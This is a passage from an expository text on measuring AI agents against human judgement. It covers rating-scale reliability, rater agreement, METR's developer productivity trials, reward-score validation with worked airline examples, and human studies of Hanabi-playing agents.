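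Attig and colleagues tested the scales on 409 people in three studies. In the first, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, with a program that followed rules drawn from human play, and with a program that had learned by playing alongside the rule-based one. In the second, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, some of which worked against the user's goal or failed to help. In the third, 133 electric-car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner on the cooperativity scale only, because a route planner is not really a teammate.

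Attig and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each partner or chatbot version:

| Scale | Statements | Average alpha | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity | 14 | 0.93 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Teaming Perception, whole | 9 | 0.88 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Team part | 3 | 0.91 | 0.88–0.96 |
| Partner part | 3 | 0.77 | 0.63–0.95 |
| Self part | 3 | 0.55 | 0.37–0.78 |

They follow the convention that 0.7 is acceptable, 0.8 good and 0.9 excellent, while 0.5 to 0.6 is poor. Only the part about the rater's own contribution scores badly. In the Hanabi study, the students' average rating of their partner fell from 4.4 for a person to 3.9 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the learned one. Their average rating of themselves barely changed, at 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6. Attig and colleagues suspect that people see themselves as cooperative whatever happens, although the game also gives players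 little chance to be uncooperative.

The three partners also differed on the cooperativity scale, with averages of 4.1, 3.7 and 2.4. But the students learned whether their partner was human just before they filled in the questionnaires. This may have affected the small gap between the person and the rule-based program. It is less likely to explain the large gap between the two programs, since the students knew both were artificial.

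### Holistic review and agreement between raters

In a holistic review, an expert examines a whole piece of work and decides whether it is good enough to use, as a software maintainer does before accepting a fix. The result is usually a grade or the share of pieces that the expert accepts. An expert can notice faults that a questionnaire doesn't cover, but two experts may notice different ones.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

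α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two specialists review the same ten airline conversations. Both accept seven, both reject one, and they disagree about two. They agree 80% of the time, but they would often agree even without reading the conversations, because 16 of their 20 verdicts are acceptances. The probability that two verdicts drawn at random from the 20 differ is 2 × 16 × 4 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.337. The specialists' actual disagreement is 0.2, so alpha is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.337, or 0.41.

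If the two raters had both accepted four conversations, both rejected four and disagreed about two, they would still have agreed 80% of the time, but alpha would have been 0.62. Klaus Krippendorff recommended relying on data only when alpha reaches about 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8. For ratings on a numerical scale, a version of the formula counts a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

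Agreement can be low even among careful raters when the judgement depends on personal taste. Two specialists who apply the same policy should reach the same verdict, but one passenger may enjoy an agent's small talk and another may find it tiresome. Averaging the passengers' ratings hides this difference.

### Consistent answers about the wrong quality

A high Cronbach's alpha shows that people answer a scale's items consistently, but not that the items measure what the scale is named after. Suppose an airline asked passengers whether its agent was friendly, pleasant and kind, and called the total "intelligence". Alpha would probably be high, because a passenger who finds an agent pleasant usually finds it kind, but the total would not measure intelligence. Kim and colleagues left perceived safety out of their analysis even after raising its alpha to 0.72, because they decided that its word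 pairs, which ask how relaxed, calm and still the rater feels, were a poor fit for safety.

A high alpha does not show that the questions all measure a single quality. When Kim and colleagues pooled all the Godspeed qualities with a separate measure of satisfaction, alpha was 0.97. Alpha rises with the number of questions, which may partly explain this result. Twenty questions with an average correlation of only 0.3 give an alpha of about 0.90.

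The raters may also have formed one overall impression of the agent and based every answer on it. Edward Thorndike called this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others. A warm manner may make an agent seem more intelligent than it is, and one foolish mistake may make it seem less friendly.

Attig and colleagues expected their cooperativity scale to correlate only weakly with perceived warmth and usefulness, but the average correlations were 0.57 and 0.53, compared with 0.74 for competence. They suggest that asking all the questions in one sitting may have inflated these figures. But cooperative agents may simply be more useful, and the correlations don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could ask about different qualities on different days, or have separate groups rate each quality.

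### Users, observers and experts

Who evaluates an agent matters as much as what they are asked. A user knows how much effort the conversation took and whether she would come back, but she is less able to explain why the agent behaved as it did. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) paired 21 club players with Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, including their mistakes. In each pair, one partner named a type of piece and the other chose the move. Maia's strength was fixed, but one player became convinced that it was making worse moves on purpose.

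An outside observer works from a transcript or a recording. She can go back over it, count the repeated questions and apply one standard to hundreds of conversations, but she has to guess how the user felt. An LLM judge has the same strengths and the same limitation. A domain expert can spot a breach of policy or a bad chess move that a user would miss, but her time is expensive, and she may approve an explanation that would confuse a customer. An airline would therefore do best to ask passengers about ease of use and specialists about policy.

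Users also know how the episode ended, which can affect their ratings. The 13 chess players who won their games rated Maia higher than the eight who lost or drew on alignment with their own plans, trust, team cohesion and satisfaction, by 0.76 to 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 6. Only the difference in cohesion was statistically significant, and one such result among four comparisons is weak evidence. Maia may also have played better in the winners' games, since even a program of fixed strength plays some games better than others. A stronger test would set the opponent's strength at random and compare ratings of games in which Maia played similarly.

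### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Unlike a rating of friendliness, a claim to have saved time can be checked with a clock. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

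The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that the saving had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine-learning experts who read a description of the study predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

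The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which is harder to judge because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

The developers also reported the measured times themselves, after each task. But Becker and colleagues had screen recordings to check these times against, and other ways of measuring the outcome showed a similar slowdown. The recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and sitting idle. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort. If they mistook ease for speed, their answers may still have been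 a fair measure of how easy the work felt.

The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR says these figures are unreliable and probably understate the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant in the original trial recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that he also held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without it.

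The evidence that people misjudge the effect is therefore older and more limited than the evidence that the effect has changed. METR (2026) knows of only one study that compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure, the original trial with 16 developers. METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. The answers were broadly consistent with one another, but METR warns that this does not show they are accurate.

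AI companies use such estimates to judge how far AI is speeding up their own research. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff had given them with little effort in informal polls. METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers how much value AI adds, rather than how much time it saves.

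## How a score is tested against human judgement

Reward scores are easier to obtain than human ratings, so developers would like to know when the score can stand in for the ratings. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a method psychologists use for such questions. An investigator gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of what she wants to predict, and computes the correlation between the two. For agents, the reward score replaces the test, and human judgement is the independent measure.

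### The steps of a validation study

An airline that hopes to choose between ten agents by reward score alone should state that decision before collecting any data, because different decisions need different kinds of agreement between the score and human judgement. To choose an agent, the airline needs a score that ranks the agents correctly. To pick out conversations for a supervisor to read, it needs a score that identifies the bad ones. To estimate how many passengers get poor service, it only needs a score that gives the right total.

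In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) test LLM judges separately on filtering individual items and on estimating totals. Suppose people reject 20 of 100 conversations and the score also rejects 20, but only four are the same. The score's estimate of a 20% rejection rate is exactly right, but using it as a filter would let through 16 bad conversations and hold back 16 good ones. The airline could expect the same result from picking 20 conversations at random.

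The airline then chooses its criterion, which here is passengers' ratings of ease of use from 1 to 5.

Next the airline samples agents and episodes. The agents should resemble the ones it will choose between, and the requests should resemble those of real passengers. Every agent should get the same requests, because an agent given harder ones could get low scores and low ratings for reasons unrelated to its quality. With 50 requests and ten agents, the airline has 500 conversations.

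Passengers rate the conversations without knowing which agent they had or what score it received. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They had 162 people do three tasks with one of six language models, after a web page had described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though the description did not affect the quality of the work. Passengers will still find out whether their flight changed, so their ratings cannot be completely blind.

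The airline can now compute the agreement. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely the agents' scores and ratings follow a straight line. Kendall's tau uses only their order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Ten agents make 45 pairs. If the scores and the ratings put 36 pairs in the same order and nine in the opposite order, Kendall's tau is (36 − 9) ÷ 45, or 0.6. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses tau to compare automatic metrics with human ratings because tau doesn't require either to follow a particular distribution.

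Finally, the airline checks whether the score is good enough for its decision. It might have agreed beforehand to trust the score if the highest-scoring agent's average rating is within 0.2 points of the highest average rating. A correlation can't replace this check. It doesn't show what success rate amounts to good service, because it would be the same if every agent's success rate were 20 percentage points higher.

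### Noise

Passengers' ratings vary with their mood, and an agent's results vary from run to run. The reliability of a measurement can be expressed as the share of its variation that reflects real differences. Random error in either measurement weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the ratings)

If the true correlation is 0.6, the score's reliability is 0.7 and the ratings' reliability is 0.5, the airline will observe a correlation of about 0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5), or 0.35. It may then conclude that the score has little to do with ease of use. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would appear as only 0.59.

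Dividing 0.35 by 0.59 recovers the true correlation of 0.6, but this correction depends on good estimates of reliability. If the airline wrongly put the reliability of its ratings at 0.3, the corrected figure would be 0.77. Collecting more ratings is safer. When *k* people rate each conversation and one person's ratings have reliability *ρ*, the reliability of their average is

*kρ* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

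Three raters would therefore raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.75, and the observed correlation from 0.35 to 0.43.

The formula for noise assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If an automatic score and the raters both favour long answers, for example, their shared error raises the correlation. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, also cite evidence that an LLM judge's correlation with people can look too high when a vague rating task leaves people very unsure of their answers.

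Even a measurement with almost no noise can measure the wrong thing. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had an LLM judge grade 2,160 episodes from τ²-bench. When the judge graded an episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own score on only 56.2% of episodes, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses. Im attributes the disagreement to the judge working from the conversation while the benchmark works from the final database.

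### Pass/fail scores

A pass/fail score cannot correlate perfectly with a quality that varies by degrees. Suppose ease of use follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and a score gives 1 to the easier half of all conversations and 0 to the rest, without a single mistake. It still treats a barely acceptable conversation the same as a superb one. Its correlation with ease of use is

height of the bell curve at the cut-off ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

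where *p* is the share of conversations that pass. For an even split this is 0.399 ÷ 0.5, or about 0.80. If 90% of conversations pass, it falls to 0.175 ÷ 0.3, or 0.58, because the score then makes no distinction among nine conversations out of ten.

Noise in the ratings lowers the maximum correlation further. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even the flawless score with an even split would reach only 0.80 × √0.5, or 0.56. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then be close to the best possible result, though it may look mediocre.

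Averaging over episodes makes the score more fine-grained. An agent that handles 50 requests can have any of 51 success rates, from 0% to 100%. The airline can then compare agents' success rates with their average ratings, although this has its own problems.

### The range of agents

Suppose the airline tests these six agents:

| Agent | Success rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 4.1 |
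| B | 71% | 3.9 |
| C | 72% | 4.0 |
| D | 73% | 3.9 |
| E | 74% | 4.1 |
| F | 20% | 2.0 |

Across agents A to E, the correlation between success rate and rating is exactly 0. Adding agent F raises it to 0.99, because F is so far from the other five that any line fitted to the data must run from F to their cluster. Kendall's tau rises only from 0 to 0.33, because it does not account for how far behind F is.

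Both correlations are correct, but they suit different decisions. The score can rule out a hopeless agent, but it does not help in choosing among the five good ones. A study that includes an obsolete model alongside current ones can therefore report a high correlation that is useless to a buyer considering only the current ones.

A real correlation can also be much weaker among similar agents. Suppose success rates and ratings have a correlation of 0.6 across a wide range of agents, and the airline keeps a shortlist whose success rates are only a third as spread out. Differences in success now cause less of the variation in ratings, while everything else that affects the ratings varies as much as before, so the expected correlation on the shortlist is about 0.24.

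### Comparing agents and comparing episodes

A reward score can correlate strongly with human ratings across agents but only weakly across individual conversations. Suppose three agents handle equal numbers of conversations and have success rates of 50%, 60% and 70%, with average ratings of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6. The correlation between success rate and average rating across the agents is 1. But if each agent's successful and failed conversations get the same average rating, and individual ratings typically vary by about a point, the correlation between success and rating across all the conversations is only about 0.01.

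An airline could have a reward score that helps it choose the agent passengers prefer but not find the conversations that annoyed them. This could happen if a stronger language model both handles records more accurately and writes more clearly. Passengers would prefer the stronger agent, but they cannot see the database, so they would not notice which of its conversations had failed.

The opposite can happen too. Here, a curt agent and a warm one handle equal numbers of requests:

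| Agent | Success rate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 80% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Warm | 60% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Success adds two points to the rating with either agent. If every conversation gets exactly the rating in the table, the correlation between success and rating across conversations is 0.86. Yet the agent with the higher success rate has the lower average rating, because the other agent is warmer, and warmth adds a point whether or not the agent succeeds. An airline that chose by reward score would therefore choose the agent that passengers like less.

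Published success rates alone aren't enough to calculate the correlation between scores and human ratings across episodes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of results for individual test items worsens the validity problems of AI benchmarks. For agents, developers would need to release each episode's score together with its human rating.

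### Base rates

Developers may also report how often people reject work that passed the automatic check. Suppose specialists reject 10% of the conversations that received a reward of 1. That might mean the score is useful or worthless, depending on how many conversations they reject overall (the base rate). Two of the airline's service desks could have the same 10%:

| Desk | Rejected with reward 1 | Rejected with reward 0 | Rejected overall |
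|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 80 of 800 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| International | 80 of 800 (10%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) |

At the domestic desk, specialists are as likely to reject a conversation with a reward of 1 as one with a reward of 0, so the score does not help predict their verdicts. At the international desk, they are nine times as likely to reject a conversation with a reward of 0. A study limited to successful conversations could not detect this difference between the desks, because specialists would not review the failed ones.

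Simple agreement is misleading when faults are rare. Im had people label 120 episodes, 11 of which contained a database change that the policy forbade. A judge that approved everything would be right about forbidden changes in 109 episodes (91%) but would catch none of them. Im's LLM judge approved 10 or 11 of the 11 episodes with forbidden changes, even when it had the policy document.

### Too few agents

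Ten agents are very few from which to estimate a correlation. Statisticians usually calculate the uncertainty with a transformation that Ronald Fisher devised, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the typical error is about the same everywhere:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

Here *r* is the correlation, *n* is the number of agents and ln is the natural logarithm. If *r* is 0.6 and *n* is 10, *z* is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.38. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *z*, from −0.05 to 1.43. Converting those limits back to correlations gives −0.05 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with both no relationship and a very strong one.

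More conversations with each agent would reduce the noise in its averages, but the correlation would still be based on only ten agents. With 50 agents and the same correlation, the interval would narrow to 0.39 to 0.75. The formula also assumes that the agents are independent, so it would understate the uncertainty if all ten were built on successive versions of one language model.

### The right order for the wrong reason

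Even a strong correlation from a large study doesn't show why the score and the ratings agree. Ranking validity requires only that a metric put agents in the same order as the criterion. If each new agent the airline buys is more pleasant than the last, release dates will rank the agents exactly as passengers do, even though a date doesn't measure ease of use. Releasing an old agent again would move it to the top of that ranking without improving it.

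*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a similar mistake in American healthcare, where models selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costly patients are the neediest. But costs also depend on access to care. Black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Cost worked best as a proxy for need among patients with similar access, so it failed when used to compare groups whose access differed.

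A reward score could fail in the same way when the airline considers a new kind of agent. If its current agents succeed mainly by asking sensible questions, their success may track ease of use well. Success would stop tracking ease of use if a new agent succeeded by questioning everyone at length. Ranking validity may be enough for a single choice among familiar agents, but a developer who wants to predict how people will judge unfamiliar ones has to know what the score measures.

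Zhu and colleagues similarly require benchmarks to have "task validity", which means that an agent should succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Many of τ-bench's airline tasks lacked it, because an agent could pass them by doing nothing.

A score can partly reflect a construct. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge and 0.60 with performance on practical problems in a laboratory. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the test is irrelevant to it. The laboratory result suggests that at least 36% is relevant, so creativity accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. Cronbach and Meehl call the lower figure tentative because the laboratory problems may also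 measure other things.

### Several qualities and several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed the best-known test of what a measurement reflects. They reasoned that every result depends partly on the quality a researcher wants to measure and partly on the method she uses. To separate the two, she has to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and compare all the correlations among the results.

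Suppose passengers rate intelligence and ease of use after their conversations, and experts rate both from transcripts. The results might look like this, with reliabilities in parentheses:

| | Intelligence, passengers | Ease, passengers | Intelligence, experts | Ease, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, passengers | (0.85) | | | |
| Ease, passengers | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Intelligence, experts | 0.40 | 0.35 | (0.80) | |
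| Ease, experts | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Different methods must agree about the same quality. Passengers and experts correlate at 0.40 on intelligence and 0.45 on ease of use, so the ratings pass if the study is large enough to rule out chance.
- That agreement must be stronger than any correlation between different qualities measured by different methods. Those are 0.35 and 0.30, so the ratings pass narrowly.
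- It must also be stronger than the correlation between different qualities measured by the same method. That is 0.70 for passengers and 0.50 for experts, so the ratings fail.
- The qualities must be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this takes at least three qualities, because two have only one relationship.

In this example, a passenger's rating of intelligence predicts her own rating of ease better than it predicts an expert's rating of intelligence. The halo effect could explain this. Thorndike suspected it when he saw a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices, which seemed unreasonably high. Campbell and Fiske object that such a correlation could also come from a real link between the qualities, and that only a second method of measurement can show which explanation is right.

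Campbell and Fiske thought that, for most measures of individual differences, two methods of measuring the same trait would correlate no more strongly than two different traits measured by the same method. In one of their examples, from 1934, students' ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applies the first three requirements to measures of six personality traits in user simulators and reports better results. In the main data set, different methods agreed significantly about the same trait in 99% of 360 tests, but only 68% of the tests met all three requirements, so a study that looked only for a significant correlation would have missed most of the failures.

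The methods also have to differ substantially. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with many degrees in between. Two LLM judges are fairly similar methods. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), scores from two small language models correlated at 0.53 with each other but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. A third LLM judge would be a weak test because it might share their biases.

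An ordinary leaderboard measures one trait by one method, as *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) points out, so it cannot meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements. A developer without the resources for a full matrix can instead change one quality and see whether the score responds. Ryan and colleagues do this with two checks based on Campbell and Fiske. Sensitivity is the share of cases in which a metric falls after a language model deliberately makes the work worse. Stability is 1 minus the average change in the metric after edits that should leave quality the same, such as rewording.

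The airline could test a measure of ease by editing its transcripts. Inserting a repeated question into each one should lower the score, while replacing some words with synonyms should leave it unchanged. τ-bench's database check would pass the synonym test but fail the repeated-question test, because neither edit changes the database and so the score would stay the same.

### When the human judgement is in dispute

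Every step so far treats human judgement as the standard, but Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is used to check. In their imagined example, psychologists take counting the dots in a test figure as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and compare it with a psychiatrist's ratings. One easy-going patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. When the test and the ratings disagree, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies with the test, the criterion or the idea of rigidity itself.

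A test can even replace the criterion it was checked against. People first judged temperature by touch, and thermometers seemed credible because they roughly agreed with it. People now trust thermometers over touch because observers agreed on the readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature, and physics eventually explained why mercury expands. A developer who dismisses passengers' complaints because an agent scored well has no comparable evidence that the score measures ease of use.

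According to Chehbouni and colleagues, human judgements of text often lack a stable definition. The original raters for SummEval, a widely used collection of machine-written summaries, judged fluency by the quality of individual sentences. Later studies that compared LLM judges with those ratings gave the judges other definitions of fluency, or none, and changed the scale. Jacobs and Wallach add that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated can create a false sense of security.

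Clearer instructions and more ratings will help if raters disagree because they are careless or the instructions are vague, but they will not settle a dispute about what counts as good. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who use "aggressiveness" differently, one only for open attacks on others and the other for hidden hostility as well. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not. Jacobs and Wallach regard such disputes as disagreements about values, which people should argue openly instead of hiding them in the choice of a formula.

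In practice, this means defining separate criteria. For each episode, Im's annotators judged whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. An airline could likewise report the score's correlation with passengers' ratings separately from its correlation with specialists' verdicts. If the score matched the specialists' verdicts but not the passengers' ratings, the airline would know what it could use the score for, whereas combining the two correlations into one figure would hide the difference.

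Some questions have more than one reasonable answer even for a single rater. Suppose ten people must answer yes or no when asked whether an agent's small talk was appropriate, and six say yes. Those six may have firmly approved while the other four firmly objected, or all ten may have thought either answer reasonable and picked one because they had to. A study that records the majority answer as correct would record "yes" in both cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) makes this criticism of research on coding, and adds that Krippendorff's alpha treats all raters as interchangeable, which may not suit a comparison between people and language models.

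Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They tested this on five commercial language models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The model that the usual method picked performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. Their performance measure reflects their own view of how to treat multiple reasonable answers, so a researcher who insists on one correct answer per comment could dispute the size of the gap. In the small talk example, their method would let the airline distinguish ten indifferent passengers from four annoyed ones.

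## Cooperative games and robots: scores against people's ratings

Researchers have compared scores with people's ratings most closely in Hanabi. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight tokens on a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Discarding earns a token back, and the third wrongly played card ends the game. The players may not talk or gesture, so people have little to judge an agent by except its moves and the team's score. Scores should therefore be more likely to predict ratings in Hanabi than in settings where an agent's voice or writing can also affect people's opinions.

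### Similar scores and a clear preference

Developers often train Hanabi agents through self-play, in which an agent plays many games with copies of itself. The copies can develop private conventions, such as using a colour hint to mean "discard your fifth card", which an outsider would not understand. According to *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

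Other-Play, a learned agent from 2020, uses a training method meant to prevent such conventions. In earlier tests it averaged 24.1 points with copies of itself and 15.8 with people. Pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules based on human conventions. They expected people to prefer Other-Play and score higher with it. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which.

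The agents' scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.709). But people favoured SmartBot over Other-Play on seven of eight direct questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood. They were split on the eighth, about which agent required more mental effort. Their comments suggest that Other-Play often required little effort because players had given up on it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

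The three players who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all still gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Across all games, the score correlated at about 0.28 with agreement that the team was playing well, but did not correlate significantly with ratings of the agent's own play.

The study had 29 participants, and scores depend on the deal, so it could have missed a moderate difference in score. The preference also depended on experience. The 19 players who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 novices did, and the novices rated the two agents about equally.

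### Eight agents and 241 people

Two agents are too few to show how well a score predicts ratings. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with eight agents at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. One agent moved at random, two followed hand-written rules (SmartBot and HolmesBot), and five had learned to play (Other-Play, Any-Play and three versions of Off-Belief).

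Each of the 241 participants played one practice game and then three more games with each of two agents. They received $5 plus $1 for each point of their average score, so they had a financial reason to value a high-scoring partner.

After each set of games, participants answered six questions on a seven-point scale about teamwork, trust, predictability, whether they and the agent understood each other's intentions, and how well the team would do in future. Siu and colleagues added up the answers to get a teamwork rating, reported on a scale from 0 to 35. They left out a separate question about how well the agent was playing, so the rating is closer to a measure of ease of working together than of intelligence.

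They also had the agents play 125 games with every other agent and measured their behaviour. They calculated the variety of an agent's actions as

*H* = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

where *p* is the share of turns on which the agent takes each of the 20 possible actions. An agent that always makes the same move gets 0, and one that uses all 20 equally gets about 3. These are the main correlations with the teamwork rating, with an asterisk for those that were not statistically significant:

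| Measure | With the random agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Team's score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with other AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05* |
| Variety of actions | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06* |

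The team's score accounts for about 12% of the variation in people's ratings when the random agent is included, and 4% when it is left out. Like agent F in the airline's test, the random agent inflates the correlation because it scores terribly and people dislike it.

The correlation between agents' average scores with other AI agents and people's ratings depends almost entirely on the random agent. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest averages, at 16.4 and 16.1, but people gave them low ratings. The three Off-Belief agents averaged 12.5 to 14.8, yet people rated them among the best. An agent's average also depends on which agents it plays with, so a different selection could have produced a different correlation.

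The best predictor of people's ratings was how strongly one player's move depended on the partner's previous move, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.33. But Siu and colleagues fitted a curve to this measure, with ratings highest in the middle, and fitted straight lines to the other measures. A curve can follow the data more closely, so the comparison slightly favours this measure.

They also conclude that an agent's score with other AI agents predicts its rating better than its score with people does. For scores with copies of itself, this is true only when the random agent is included. Without the random agent, scores with separately trained agents of the same type predicted ratings slightly better (0.23) than scores with people did, but only the five learned agents have such scores. The comparison is also uneven because an agent's score with other agents is averaged over many games, while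 each person's score comes from three games and depends heavily on luck. Averaging the human scores for each agent would have been a fairer test.

### Learned agents that people liked

The ratings of the Off-Belief agents show that people don't dislike learned partners in general, as the 2021 experiment could suggest. The first version learns to act only on what the cards and hints literally show. The second assumes that its partner plays like the first, and so on up to the fourth. People who know no private conventions can probably follow such play more easily. The fourth version also scored 24.2 when paired with a copy of itself, the highest of all eight agents, so an agent can have both a high score and high ratings.

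The Off-Belief agents also scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did, but lower with other AI agents. The score with people may therefore be a better guide for choosing among these agents than a correlation of 0.20 suggests. A developer who relied on the score with other AI agents would have wrongly chosen Other-Play or Any-Play.

The larger experiment also weakens the 2021 finding that people clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, since the two received similar teamwork ratings. Experience may explain the difference. Most of the 29 earlier players considered themselves experienced, while only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. In the Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues, students rated a learned program far below a rule-based one. An agent's learning method therefore seems to affect people's ratings more than whether it learns at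 all.

### Obviously bad moves

Some moves look foolish to any attentive partner. Examples are discarding a card that hints have shown to be playable, which throws away a guaranteed point, and playing a card that hints have shown to be unplayable, which brings the team closer to losing. Game theorists call such moves *dominated* because another available move is better whatever the partner does. Siu and colleagues judged whether moves were dominated one turn at a time, since people can rarely see much further ahead.

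In games between agents, every agent except the random one discarded a known playable card on at most 0.5% of its turns. With the random agent excluded, the fitted teamwork rating drops by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale, for each extra percentage point of such discards. This extrapolates beyond the data, because none of those agents came near a full percentage point. Including the random agent, which made such discards on 4.1% of its turns, reduces the estimated drop to 2.5 points. The agents also differed in many other ways, so the correlation does not show that the discards caused the low ratings.

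Playing a card known to be unplayable seems to raise ratings when the random agent is included, with a correlation of 0.33. The correlation is positive because the random agent and HolmesBot lost so quickly that they rarely held such a card. Without those two agents, the correlation is about −0.16.

Players' complaints during the game are better evidence, because they concern particular moves. Siu and colleagues let participants press a button labelled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" and deliberately gave no examples of what counted. The agent had discarded a known playable card in 13% of the presses that followed a discard, and had played a known unplayable card in 43% of the presses that followed a play.

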